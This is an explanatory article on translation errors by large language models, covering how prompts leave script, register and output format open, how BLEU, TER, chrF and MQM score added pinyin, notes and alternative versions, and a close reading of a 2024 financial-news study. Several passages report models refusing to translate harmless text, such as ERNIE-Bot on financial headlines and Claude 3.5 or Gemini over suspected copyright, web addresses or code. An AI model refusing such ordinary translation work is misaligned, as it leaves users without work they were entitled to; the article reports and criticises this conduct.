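# Prompt-caused and persistent errors in translation by large language models

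## What a translation prompt leaves open and how the output is scored

Machine translation is the use of software to translate text from one human language into another. From the mid-2010s, the usual tool was a neural network that engineers trained specifically for translation, using large collections of sentences paired with human translations. Large language models, which developers train on general text and then tune to answer requests in a chat, have since taken over much of the work. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that most of the 36 teams at the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where research groups test their systems each year on a shared set of texts, built on such a model.

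A dedicated translation system takes a sentence and a target language and returns one sentence. It may mistranslate, repeat itself or drop a clause, but it adds hardly any notes to the reader because its training pairs contain hardly any. A chat-tuned model takes a prompt, which is the whole text that the user sends: the instruction, any context or sample translations, and the passage itself. Its reply may contain other text alongside or instead of a translation. *ChiKhaPo* (2025), a vocabulary test covering many languages, found that models asked to translate a sentence often supplied background on its subject instead, and reworded its prompts to ask explicitly for a translation. *Bridging the Linguistic Divide* (Gain, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2025) reports that models without instruction tuning sometimes keep generating text after the translation is complete, and that cutting the output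 at the first line break does not reliably fix this.

In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026) write that traditional systems and metrics treat a translation as a function of the source text alone, $t = f(s)$. A language model can also take an instruction $c$ about purpose and readers, so that $t = f(s, c)$. Merx and colleagues think it plausible that when the user leaves out $c$, the model defaults to the written style that dominates its training text.

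### One short request

Suppose a user types "Translate this into Chinese" above the headline "Fed holds rates steady", about the US central bank. A Beijing newspaper might print 美联储维持利率不变, which is a good translation, but the request also allows other translations.

Chinese has two standard sets of characters. Mainland China and Singapore use the simplified set, which the government in Beijing introduced in the 1950s and which has fewer strokes in many characters. Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau kept the traditional set, in which the same headline reads 美聯儲維持利率不變. Four of the nine characters look different, but the words, their order and their pronunciation are the same. Many readers can make out both sets, but a publisher needs one of them. Vocabulary also varies by region. A Taipei newspaper would call the Fed 聯準會, not 美聯儲, so converting the text character by character can give the right script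 but the wrong word. WMT (2026) lists simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese for Taiwan as two different target languages for its 2026 task.

Pinyin is the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, with accents for the tones, as in *Měiliánchǔ wéichí lìlǜ bùbiàn*. Children in China learn it at school, many people type with it, and foreign learners rely on it heavily, but newspapers do not print it next to their articles. Pinyin under the characters makes the headline more useful to a learner, but an editor would have to delete it, and the model cannot tell from the request which of them is asking.

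The request also doesn't specify the readers, register or text type. A headline is terse, but the same words inside an article would probably be translated as a fuller sentence. Register can change the grammar. Merx and colleagues asked a 27-billion-parameter model to translate the English sentence "I am glad that you agree" into French. Without further instruction, it used the formal *vous*. When told that this was a sarcastic chat message between two female friends, it switched to *tu* and a lighter phrasing. Both versions are acceptable French, but the first would sound stiff between friends.

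A prompt can also leave open how many versions the model should give and whether it should add comments. The prompt in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) specifies only one translation, on the first line, with no explanations and nothing after it. It also has a slot for task-specific instructions, where a request about register would go. The script of the translation depends on what the researchers write in the slot for the target language.

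An underspecified request is a prompt that leaves open something the evaluator will judge. Whether a request is underspecified therefore depends as much on the evaluator as on the wording. For example, "Translate this into Chinese" is underspecified if the scorer compares the output with a single reference translation in simplified characters, but not if any correct Chinese is acceptable.

Evidence from programming suggests that running a vague request several times often fails to reveal that it is vague, because the model may respond the same way each time. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested models on deliberately vague coding tasks, with ten attempts at each. Depending on the model and the benchmark, all ten programs behaved indistinguishably on 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks. The same caution applies to translation, where a model that returns simplified characters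 ten times out of ten may just have a strong default.

### What the scores compare

BLEU, the oldest of the metrics still in wide use, comes from Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU* (2002). It compares the output with one or more reference translations, that is, translations by people, and counts shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. For each length *n*, the precision $p_n$ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference. No n-gram earns credit more often than it occurs in any single reference. Without that limit an output consisting of "the" seven times would score perfectly against "The cat is on the mat"; with it, the output gets 2/7. The full formula is

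$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \log p_n\right), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

where *c* is the length of the output, *r* the length of the reference, *N* normally 4 and each weight $w_n$ then 1/4. The factor BP, the brevity penalty, lowers the score of outputs that are too short. Results run from 0 to 1, though most papers multiply them by 100.

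BLEU does not measure meaning, so a correct paraphrase loses points. Papineni and colleagues scored a human translator on about 500 sentences and got 0.3468 against four references and 0.2571 against two. Gain and colleagues describe an early comparison in which GPT-4 scored lower on BLEU than Google's translation service, but human judges preferred GPT-4 without knowing which system was which.

BLEU scores also depend on how the scorer splits and normalises the reference text. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) found that common ways of doing this moved the score of the same output by up to 1.8 points, more than many papers report as an improvement. The problem is worse for Chinese, which has no spaces between words, so the scorer has to decide where to split the text. *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (2020) ran Chinese sentences through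 a separate script first because the splitting method it used for other languages did not support Chinese.

Translation Edit Rate (TER) is the smallest number of edits that would turn the output into the reference, divided by the number of words in the reference, so lower is better. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word, or moves a run of words. An example in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) shows that TER can penalize wording that differs from the reference but means the same. The reference begins "Saudi Arabia denied this week" and the output begins "This week the Saudis denied". Apart from the word "American", which the output omits, the two sentences mean the same, but the output needs 4 edits against 13 reference words, a TER of 31%.

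chrF (character n-gram F-score) compares runs of characters, usually up to six, instead of words. Chinese text therefore does not need to be split into words, but two written forms of the same character still count as a mismatch. The score combines precision with recall, the share of the reference's runs that the output contains.

COMET is a family of neural networks trained to predict the score a human judge would give. Most versions take the source, the output and a reference; some do without the reference. They can give a paraphrase a high score, which the counting metrics mostly cannot, but they don't usually take the user's instruction as input. When Merx and colleagues added instructions about the translation's purpose, scores from one version, XCOMET-XL, fell by 0.014 to 0.049 across five languages, while ratings from a language model that they had checked against native speakers went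 up. Rankings of systems based on these metrics can also differ from human rankings. At WMT in 2025, an automatic ranking that combined several such metrics with language-model judges put one entry first in all but one language pair, but human evaluators then placed it considerably lower.

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), human annotators mark each faulty stretch of text and give it a type, such as omission or wrong terminology, and a severity. In a common weighting, a minor error counts as one point and a major error as five. In 2025, Kocmi and colleagues used MQM for two language pairs and a lighter scheme for the others, in which annotators mark errors as minor or major and add an overall score from 0 to 100. MQM describes what is wrong with a text, not why it went wrong. An annotator who has not read the prompt cannot know, for example, whether the user wanted traditional characters.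 The WMT organisers addressed this problem in 2026. In *Questions about WMT26 General MT and MT Test Suites*, Kocmi (2026) told a participant that annotators would see the same instructions as the systems and would treat a failure to follow them as a translation error.

The table below shows how the counting metrics score different kinds of fault in translations of the earlier headline, with the simplified-character version as the only reference. For BLEU and TER, each Chinese character and each pinyin word counts as one unit. chrF gives recall twice the weight of precision. BLEU was designed for whole test sets, so a single headline only illustrates the arithmetic.

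| Output | BLEU | TER | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| Same, followed by its pinyin | 65 | 44% | 55 |
| Same, in traditional characters | 32 | 44% | 23 |
| "Exchange rate" in place of "interest rate" | 60 | 11% | 46 |

Only the last output would misinform a reader. It differs from the reference by one character (汇率 for 利率), has the best TER of the three imperfect outputs, and scores much higher than the traditional-character headline on BLEU and chrF. A drop in any of these scores is therefore weak evidence of which kind of fault caused it.

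### Where a lost point comes from

When a benchmark marks an output down, the fault may be in the prompt, the model or the scoring. The headline in traditional characters could be an example of any of these. If the prompt asked only for "Chinese", it left the script open and the model picked one. If the prompt asked for simplified characters, the model failed to follow it. If the prompt asked for Chinese as written in Hong Kong but the scorer compared the output with a simplified reference, the output may be correct and the scoring at fault. The output and its score are the same in all three cases, so they can only be told apart by reading the prompt and the reference.

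Scoring can also go wrong earlier, at extraction, the step that isolates the translation from the rest of the output. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *TransClean*, point out that standard evaluation software assumes the output contains only the translation. The best extraction tool they tested recovered exactly the right text in 54% of artificial cases and 52% of real ones. Exact matching is a strict test, but a benchmark that relies on such a tool will count some of the tool's mistakes as the model's. A shared prompt can also bias a comparison. Kocmi and colleagues used one generic set-up to collect translations from every language model they tested, and they warn that this may disadvantage models tuned to particular translation instructions.

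Researchers do not agree on how to classify these cases. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) counts output in the wrong language, refusals and irrelevant text as hallucination, along with invented content. *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) gives refusals, irrelevant output and ignored instructions labels of their own, so that they can be excluded when measuring how hard a text is to translate. Vasileva (2026), drawing on work at a translation company, points out in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* that a good human translator would also supply some of the explanations that models add. The automatic judge in *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) gives one mark for following the instruction and another for the translation, which at least distinguishes a correct translation with an unwanted note from a wrong translation. Fu, Si and colleagues (2024), in *FFN*, a study of financial news,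 list the faults of two chatbots by type and link some of them, such as added pinyin, to prompts written in English.

Testing whether an error comes from the prompt requires changing only the prompt. If the error disappears and stays away on repeated runs, it is prompt-fixable. If it remains under every prompt tried, it is persistent. The persistent label is weaker because nobody tries every prompt, and a model can fail under all the prompts tested and still have the ability the task needs.

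Merx and colleagues had Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, translate 504 English sentences into Ukrainian. It produced the wrong language or no translation for 16.5% of them when the prompt included an instruction about purpose, and for about 2.6% when it did not. Judged by those two prompts alone, the remaining 2.6% would count as persistent. The researchers then trained a small set of extra weights for the model on a larger model's translations, and the failure rate fell to zero with the instruction still in the prompt. Extra weights trained only on Ukrainian also cut the failures in Javanese from 45.5% to 7.6%, so the model probably already had much of the ability to translate into Javanese on instruction, and the original prompt had not brought it out.

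## The 2024 study that sorted errors into two groups

The financial news study that linked English prompts to added pinyin was mainly meant to build a test set. Fu and colleagues, at Shanghai International Studies University, divide the errors into those a prompt can prevent and those that come from the model itself in two sentences at the end of their error analysis. They did not test this division experimentally, but they published enough of their prompts, scores and sample outputs for a reader to check it.

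The FFN test set has 1,013 passages and 809 headlines in English and simplified Chinese, dated 2014 to 2023. The compilers picked them by hand from news sites including CNN, Fox News and China Daily, because an earlier corpus scraped from the Financial Times site contained many mismatched texts and leftover web code. The passages average about 69 English words and the headlines fewer than nine.

Two chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Baidu's ERNIE-Bot, translated the set in both directions. The researchers compared them with DeepL and Google Translate, which take no prompt. They also trained a fifth system on a cleaned-up version of the Financial Times corpus, but it always scored below 8 BLEU points, which they attribute to its small training set.

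The chatbots received four prompts. Two are in English, "Translate these sentences from [SRC] to [TGT]:" and "Please provide the [TGT] translation for these sentences:", where [SRC] and [TGT] stand for the source and target languages. The other two are Chinese versions of these. None mentions finance, a newspaper or a reader, and none asks for a single version or for the translation only. They call the text "sentences" even when it is a headline. The paper does not specify whether the target slot read "Chinese" or "simplified Chinese".

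### What the scores show

| System | Text | Chinese–English: BLEU | TER | chrF | English–Chinese: BLEU | TER | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Passages | 22.30 | 70.99 | 68.64 | 23.08 | 58.14 | 44.73 |
| ChatGPT | Headlines | 15.24 | 106.08 | 59.57 | 17.94 | 120.75 | 40.82 |
| ERNIE-Bot | Passages | 23.71 | 69.34 | 67.53 | 25.98 | 55.05 | 46.26 |
| ERNIE-Bot | Headlines | 16.64 | 104.40 | 56.21 | 24.25 | 96.30 | 42.93 |
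| DeepL | Passages | 29.41 | 61.96 | 70.97 | 25.89 | 55.89 | 45.20 |
| DeepL | Headlines | 20.97 | 74.47 | 58.10 | 29.88 | 60.35 | 47.92 |
| Google | Passages | 27.69 | 62.72 | 70.07 | 30.12 | 49.91 | 50.08 |
| Google | Headlines | 34.57 | 70.27 | 66.64 | 34.16 | 55.56 | 50.79 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that the translation services generally outperform the chatbots, especially on headlines. On English–Chinese passages, however, ERNIE-Bot scores slightly better than DeepL on all three metrics.

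The study treats the TER scores for headlines as clear evidence that the services are more accurate. But the number of edits can't exceed the length of the longer of the two texts, so a TER above 100% means that at least some outputs were longer than their references. ChatGPT, for example, followed its translation of a headline about Disney with a 31-word note on how translations can vary. The reference has seven words, so the edits needed to delete the note add more than 440 percentage points to that headline's TER. Across all the English headlines, about 70 notes of that length would account for the entire 32-point gap between ChatGPT and DeepL.

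Wordiness must have contributed too. ChatGPT's Chinese version of a headline about the Shanghai stock exchange contains no added text, but it has 18 characters against nine in the reference, and its TER is above 160%. Fu and colleagues did not rescore the outputs with the added text removed, so the headline scores don't show how much worse the chatbots' translations were.

The passages are stronger evidence in favor of the translation services. The researchers report no pinyin, double scripts, notes or alternative versions there, yet DeepL scores seven BLEU points higher than ChatGPT from Chinese to English. That gap probably reflects the wording of the translations, though BLEU can't distinguish better wording from wording that is just closer to the reference.

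Some of the references are also questionable. The Chinese reference for the English headline "Doubt cast on plan to link up with Shanghai stock exchange" names the Shanghai–London Stock Connect. The English doesn't mention London, so a system given only the headline lacked the information to match the reference. In a passage on US inflation, economic data "raised the specter" of higher interest rates. The chatbot correctly translated this as the data causing worry about higher rates, but in the reference, people came to doubt them.

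Google Translate's scores are also odd, because it is the only system with a higher BLEU score on headlines than on passages in both directions. Fox News publishes in English, so a person or a machine must have translated its articles into Chinese. The paper says only that the compilers repeatedly corrected "the translated results". If some of those results came from Google Translate, its scores would be too high.

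### The fourteen problem types

After the scoring, the researchers read the chatbots' outputs and named fourteen types of problem. The last column shows where they place each type.

| Problem type | Where they found it | An example from the study | Placed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to translate | ERNIE-Bot, passages and headlines | The Shanghai headline brings a suggestion to consult "relevant websites" | Model |
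| Answer instead of translation | ERNIE-Bot, passages and headlines | A headline asks whether China's industrial heartland can revive; the output argues that it can | Model |
| Added pinyin | ChatGPT, headlines | The Shanghai headline in Chinese, then the whole sentence in pinyin | Prompt |
| Traditional characters | ChatGPT, headlines | A headline on the digital economy appears once in each script | Prompt |
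| Notes | Both, headlines | A headline on China, Russia and the dollar, then an explanation of what it means | Prompt |
| Multiple outcomes | Both, headlines | Three English versions of a headline on Chinese–Russian trade ties | Prompt |
| Source text returned | ERNIE-Bot, headlines | 中金股票便宜吗 ("Is CICC stock cheap?") comes back in Chinese | Model |
| Omission | Both, passages | "Hotter-than-expected" is missing from a sentence on economic data | Model |
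| Financial terms | Both, passages and headlines | "Bracket creep", a tax term, becomes 阶梯效应, "staircase effect" | Model |
| Punctuation | Both, passages and headlines | The Inflation Reduction Act lacks the marks 《 》 that Chinese puts around titles | Model |
| Names of companies and organisations | Both, passages and headlines | The retailer Target becomes 目标公司, "target company" | Model |
| Tense | Both, headlines | Competition "has intensified", where the reference has "intensifies" | Model |
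| Extended meaning | Both, headlines | "Year of the tortoise", about slow growth, becomes a literal tortoise | Model |
| Sentence pattern | Both, headlines | "There is a severe shortage of chocolate", where the reference has a noun phrase | Model |

According to Fu and colleagues, pinyin, traditional characters, notes and multiple outcomes "can all be avoided by changing the prompts". They write that the other ten types reflect how well the models translate and that changing the prompt does not completely eliminate them. In their conclusion, they are slightly more cautious about the first group, writing that changes to the prompt can mitigate these problems.

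### What the division rests on

Asking for the translation and nothing else is the obvious remedy for added text, and it may well have worked. In *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs*, a study of eight other language models, Briakou, Liu and colleagues (2024) mention in a footnote that such a request "works quite well". But none of the four prompts in Fu and colleagues' experiment makes this request, so the experiment can't show whether it would have helped.

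The paper reports pinyin and double scripts only under the English prompts, and suggests that ChatGPT treated a person writing in English as someone who might not read Chinese. If these errors never occurred under the Chinese prompts, changing the language of the request was enough to prevent them. The paper gives no such comparison for notes or multiple outcomes, so it is only a reasonable guess that changing the prompt would prevent those too.

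Even for pinyin, the prompt was only part of the cause. The study used the same prompts for passages and headlines, but all four supposedly avoidable error types appeared only in translations of headlines, probably because a short text gives the model little context. Both chatbots also received the same prompts, and only ChatGPT added pinyin or a second script. An error that depends on the model and the text can still be one that a better prompt would remove.

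The paper also marks each error type as present or absent for each chatbot and kind of text without counting cases, so a tick could stand for one headline or several hundred. The descriptions indicate frequency only with phrases such as "in some instances" for pinyin and "albeit infrequently" for double scripts. The ticks aren't separated by prompt either, so they can't show whether an error occurred under all four prompts or only one. The paper doesn't mention repeated runs, which would help separate the effect of a prompt from chance.

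The BLEU scores hardly vary by prompt. For each combination of chatbot, kind of text and translation direction, the standard deviation across the four prompts is between 0.15 and 0.85 points. ChatGPT's Chinese headlines, where the pinyin appeared, averaged 18.2 under the Chinese prompts and 17.7 under the English ones. Pinyin on about one headline in twenty would be enough to explain that gap, but it may also mean nothing, because ERNIE-Bot, which added no pinyin, shows a slightly larger gap in favor of the English prompts.

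Similar scores also don't prove that the prompt is unimportant. The four prompts were nearly paraphrases of one another, and BLEU can miss an improvement that people notice. In *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models* (Lai and Li, 2026), GPT-5.2 translated Spanish editorials into Chinese. Automatic metrics ranked the plainest prompt first, but human annotators preferred one that described the publication and the translator's role.

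### Errors that may be on the wrong side

Refusal is the error whose classification is most doubtful. Fu and colleagues attribute it to the model, yet they report that ERNIE-Bot sometimes refused a text under one prompt and translated it under another. They take this as a sign that the model is unstable. Without repeated runs, the difference could be due to chance or to the prompt's wording, but in either case the error does not persist under every prompt. The published refusal also reads like a canned message, so a content filter outside the model may have produced it.

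Refusal rates in other models depend partly on the prompt. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, refused at most 3% of social media translation requests with a plain prompt, and up to 8% when the prompt included translation guidelines. The guidelines included an instruction to preserve profanity, which probably caused the extra refusals. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) reports that badly garbled instructions can also make a model return an error message or ask for clarification instead of translating. Financial headlines contain little profanity and Fu and colleagues' prompts were clear, so neither result explains what ERNIE-Bot did.

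The prompt may also have caused ERNIE-Bot to answer the headline about China's industrial heartland. The headline is a question, and the prompt sets it off only with a colon. Quotation marks around it, or a line saying the text is for translation only, might have stopped the model from answering.

Several of the faults in the headline translations are about style. "There is a severe shortage of chocolate" gives the meaning of the Chinese correctly, but it is a full sentence. Chinese verbs have no tense endings, so the present tense of "intensifies" comes from the habits of English headline writers. The prompt asked for a translation of "these sentences" and never said that the text was a headline. Adding the word "headline" might fix both faults, and later experiments with fuller briefs give some idea of how much such additions help.

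An editor could state the punctuation rule for the missing title marks in one line. The name inside the marks is harder because the paper gives one Chinese name for the Inflation Reduction Act in its comment on the error and another in its reference translation, while the chatbot wrote a third. With a glossary, the model would at least have the name the publisher wants.

A glossary could also supply the Chinese names of Target and of the brewer AB InBev, which one output left in English. Translating "Target company" literally as 目标公司 is especially unfortunate in financial news, because that is the usual Chinese term for a company that someone wants to take over. Fu and colleagues suggest that the models' data has no entry for such names. That could be true even if a glossary fixed the error, since the prompt would be supplying knowledge the model lacked. The study treats errors that a prompt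 can fix and errors that are the model's fault as mutually exclusive, but an error in a name or technical term can be both.

Some examples would probably need more than one remedy. A translator would need the article to know that "Year of the tortoise" is about slow growth. But the chatbot's 年之龟 is wrong even as a literal translation, because it means something like "tortoise of the year". Another headline reports a rise in China's ODI, or outward direct investment, and the chatbot translated the abbreviation as a meaningless phrase about phone calls. Telling the model that the text was financial news might have helped, but nothing in the request suggested phone calls.

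The missing "hotter-than-expected" is the best candidate for an error caused by the model rather than the prompt. The words were in the passage, and translating them required no information about readers or house style. But this is one output from one unnamed prompt, and the researchers did not try asking the model to check for omissions.

The prompt group has problems too. ChatGPT's example of a multiple outcome has the English headline "Law to improve financial stability" as the source, five more English headlines as the output, and a Chinese reference. The source and reference may be swapped in the table, in which case ChatGPT translated a Chinese headline five times. If the table is correct, ChatGPT paraphrased the headline instead of translating it, and asking for a single version might have produced just one English paraphrase.

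Asking for simplified characters would probably have removed the second version of the digital economy headline. Even a reader in Taiwan who wanted that version would have found fault with it, because it uses the Taiwanese word for "quality" (品質) but the mainland word for "digital" (數字 instead of 數位). The pinyin example also misspells the last word of the Chinese sentence, 质疑, which is pronounced *zhìyí* but which ChatGPT spelled *zhìwèn*.

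### How much of the study still applies

The sample outputs are still useful because they show real faults next to the source and reference, with enough detail for readers to dispute the labels, as in the tortoise and Inflation Reduction Act examples. The test set also pairs headlines with longer passages from the same field, so anyone can repeat the comparison that linked added text to headlines, this time counting the additions and using a prompt that asks only for the translation.

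The study would be hard to repeat on the original models. Fu and colleagues give the address of the public ChatGPT site but not the model version. The free version there ran on GPT-3.5 until July 2024, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT's free tier just got its biggest upgrade since 2022* (2024). Even the newer GPT-4o left ChatGPT in February 2026, as OpenAI (2026) announced. The 2024 versions that developers can still use are due to shut down on January 14, 2027, according to a list from OpenAI. Baidu has reached ERNIE 5.5 and released one version of it for anyone to download in November 2026, as TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026) reports.

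The ranking of chatbots below translation services is also out of date. *HardMTBench* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 systems, all told to give only the translation, on 10,000 difficult pairs of Chinese and English texts from 12 fields, including finance. A language model graded the results from 0 to 100. GPT-5.5 scored 91.4 into English and 92.7 into Chinese, while Microsoft Translator scored 77.8 and 78.4. The test did not include DeepL or Google Translate, but another dedicated service, Qwen-MT-Plus, came close to GPT-5.5 with 89.3 and 90.2.

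Financial terms may be a more lasting problem. Finance had the highest average grade of the 12 fields, at 92, yet on average only 58% of its annotated terms appeared in the expected form. Li and colleagues call the 58% a lower bound because their matching counts correct synonyms as misses.

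## Pinyin, notes and alternative translations: why models add text and what stops it

Fu and colleagues did not test their claim that a better prompt would prevent pinyin, second scripts, notes and alternative versions in headlines. Other researchers have since counted how often chat models add text to a translation, and a few have measured what prevents this.

### Why the reply runs past the translation

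A language model generates its reply one token (a word, a character or part of a word) at a time and stops when it generates a special end token. A dedicated translation system nearly always generates this token right after the translation. A chat-tuned model was trained on conversations, in which people who ask about a foreign phrase often get an explanation and like it, so it may stop there or add a note, a transcription or a second version. What it does depends on the model, the passage and small cues in the prompt.

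The language of the request is one such cue. Fu and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have added pinyin for a reader who knew no Chinese. A simpler explanation is that English writing about Chinese phrases, such as in textbooks and on language forums, often includes pinyin, so an English request makes pinyin a likely continuation whoever the reader is. Nobody has tested either explanation on ChatGPT. If either is right, telling the model that the text is for a Chinese newspaper should make pinyin less likely.

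Short passages cause a different problem because they allow more possible translations. For the English line "more miniature stuff", Gemini 1.5 Pro gave both the colloquial German *Miniaturkram* and the neutral *Miniatursachen*, and explained that the choice depended on the context. Mistral Large did much the same with an English compliment that ended in "well done, you!", giving one Russian version with the informal "you" and one with the formal. The rest of the conversation would probably have shown which to use, but the model had only one line. Two labelled versions may be the most useful answer for a person in a chat window, but a benchmark requires a single translation.

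Ambiguity explains alternative versions better than it explains pinyin, which doesn't clarify the meaning. Pinyin, too, appeared only with headlines, probably because a single line with a request to translate it looks like a learner's question and a 69-word paragraph doesn't.

### Eight models at WMT in 2024

Briakou and colleagues at Google studied translations that the WMT organisers collected in 2024 from eight general-purpose models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4, Llama 3 70B, Mistral Large, Command R+, Phi-3 Medium and Aya 23. The target languages were Chinese, Czech, German, Hindi, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Ukrainian. The organisers' prompt put three sample translations before each passage, as earlier turns in the conversation. It did not ask the models to return only the translation.

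To find the added text, the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro label every output, using separate prompts to detect refusals to translate, multiple translations and comments. They checked the flagged outputs by hand and found that about 90% of the labels were right. They give no figure for outputs the model missed, so the true counts could be higher. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also one of the eight models under study, and the researchers did not check whether a different model would have flagged the same outputs.

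At least one of the eight models refused to translate or added text for between 5% (German) and 13% (Czech) of the passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so most often, followed by Mistral Large and Claude 3.5. GPT-4 and Aya 23 had so few cases that the researchers attributed them to labelling errors. All eight models received the same instruction and the same three examples, so the prompt alone can't explain why only some of them added text.

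| What set it off | Source text | What the model returned |
|---|---|---|
| Text that is not ordinary language | An HTML tag | Gemini 1.5 Pro: an explanation in Japanese that code cannot be translated |
| Suspected copyright | A line of dialogue about alarm clocks | Claude 3.5: an offer to paraphrase it, in case it was a quotation or a lyric |
| A fragment | "is was" | Mistral Large: a request for a complete sentence |
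| A choice of register | "more miniature stuff" | Gemini 1.5 Pro: two German versions with advice on when to use each |
| A local convention | A price of 699 dollars | Claude 3.5: a German sentence and a note that it had changed dollars to euros |
| A cultural reference | "Cerberus", in a story about fighting machines | Command R+: a translator's note on Greek mythology inside the Chinese sentence |

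Refusals were the most common kind. Their main triggers were content the model treated as harmful or copyrighted, and strings such as web addresses, emojis or code. Claude 3.5 refused mostly over safety and copyright. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large refused mostly over the strings, although the correct translation of a web address is the same address, unchanged. Phi-3 Medium and Aya 23 sometimes returned nothing. Mistral Large, Phi-3 Medium and Command R+ sometimes refused to translate a passage into one language but translated it into another.

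Social media posts accounted for 68% of the refusals and news for only 3%. By comparison, ERNIE-Bot's refusals of financial headlines in the study by Fu and colleagues look unusual, though ERNIE-Bot was not among the eight models.

Among the outputs that contained a translation plus added text, 83% had alternative translations, usually with a hint about when each would fit. The rest had one translation and a note. Briakou and colleagues found that the main trigger was a short passage with too little context, which matches the pattern in the financial headlines. One team member sorted these outputs by hand, so the 83% depends on one person's judgment.

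The notes aren't always reliable. Claude 3.5 translated a post ending in the hashtag "#firetemple" into Japanese, including the hashtag, and then added a note that it had kept the hashtag in English. The note about the price is accurate, but it describes a mistake, because 699 dollars and 699 euros are different amounts.

### What a second script does to the score

The effect of added text on a score is easiest to see in one example from the financial news study. The headline was "Digital economy helps empower China's high-quality development", and the reference has 13 characters:

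数字经济助力中国高质量发展

ChatGPT returned the headline in simplified characters with an English label, and then again in traditional characters with another label:

数字经济有助于赋能中国的高质量发展。(Simplified Chinese) 數字經濟有助於賦能中國的高品質發展。(Traditional Chinese)

The table counts each character, punctuation mark, bracket and English word as one token.

| Text scored | Tokens | Tokens that match | BLEU | Edits needed | TER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
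| Simplified version alone | 18 | 12 | 37.4 | 6 | 46% |
| Whole output | 44 | 12 | 14.5 | 32 | 246% |

The simplified version contains every character of the reference except 力. It is five tokens longer than the reference, so the six edits are five deletions and one replacement. One deletion removes the full stop, which is unnecessary in a headline.

The simplified translation is the same in both rows. The traditional version and the two labels add 26 tokens. Five of the traditional characters (字, 助, 中, 高 and 展) look the same in both scripts and appear in the reference, but only once each, and the simplified version has already matched them. The number of matches therefore stays at 12 while the number of tokens more than doubles. The 26 extra deletions against a 13-character reference add 200 percentage points to TER.

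From English to Chinese, ChatGPT's TER on headlines was about 60 points worse than DeepL's. If giving a translation in two scripts added 200 points to a headline's TER, such outputs would have to make up about 30% of the headlines to produce that gap. Fu and colleagues describe them as infrequent, so most of the gap must have other causes, such as pinyin, notes and wordier translations.

Briakou and colleagues show that added text can also change which model ranks highest. They ranked the eight models with the neural metric MetricX-23 and grouped models whose scores did not differ significantly. On the full WMT data, Gemini 1.5 Pro was in the top group for two of the eight languages. When they removed every passage on which any model had refused to translate or had added text, it was in the top group for six. Chinese was the only language for which the ranking didn't change.

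For German and Spanish they repeated the comparison with human MQM scores, where lower is also better:

| Model | German, all passages | German, after removal | Spanish, all passages | Spanish, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.20 | 1.36 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Claude 3.5 | 2.28 | 1.56 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 | 1.58 | 1.59 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Mistral Large | 1.93 | 1.82 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
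| Command R+ | 2.01 | 2.02 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Removing the passages hardly changed the scores of GPT-4 and Command R+, so those passages were probably not much harder to translate than the others. The scores of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 improved because of how these models had handled the removed passages.

The researchers conclude that current evaluations penalize wordy models unfairly. That is reasonable for alternatives and notes, but the researchers also removed refusals, and a model should lose points for refusing to translate a harmless sentence. Claude 3.5's flagged outputs were mainly refusals, which makes much of its improvement weak evidence of unfair scoring. To isolate the effect of notes, they could have kept the flagged passages, deleted the notes and rescored the translations.

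In the human scores, two models could also lose very different numbers of points for similar behavior. Annotators put these outputs in several error categories, mostly addition, omission and non-translation, with penalties ranging from 5 to 25 points.

### Asking for the translation only

*Prompting LLMs* (Javorský, Bojar and Yvon, 2025) measured how much it helps to ask for only the translation. The paper was studying how to control translation length for dubbing, and the models kept adding explanations that spoiled the measurements.

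The researchers gave eight open models 200 English sentences from recorded talks to translate into German, French and Spanish. Each prompt contained five sample translations, and they repeated the test with ten different sets of samples. They then ran all the tests again with "output translation only" at the end of the prompt. To estimate how often the models added text, they counted outputs that continued after a line break.

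| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B and 70B) | 99–100% | 0–3% |
| Gemma 2 (9B and 27B) | 100% | 0–2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 29–38% | 15–20% |
| Mistral 7B | 9–19% | 1–3% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 5–12% | 1–3% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0% | 0% |

The ranges cover all three languages and, for models tested in two sizes, both sizes. Only the prompt changed, and the effect held on average over ten sets of examples, so for most of these models, changing the prompt could largely fix the added text. Mixtral is the exception. The instruction only roughly halved its rate, and it may have added more text than the table shows, because notes on the same line as the translation aren't counted. In the later German tests, which all used the instruction and ignored everything after the first line break, Mixtral's output was still about 40% longer than the English source, compared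 with about 15% for the human translations.

Javorský and colleagues say their models were not instruction-tuned. That seems doubtful, because one Llama reply begins "Based on the provided examples, here is a possible translation", which is how a chat-tuned model writes. If the models were not instruction-tuned, the results would apply less to chatbots.

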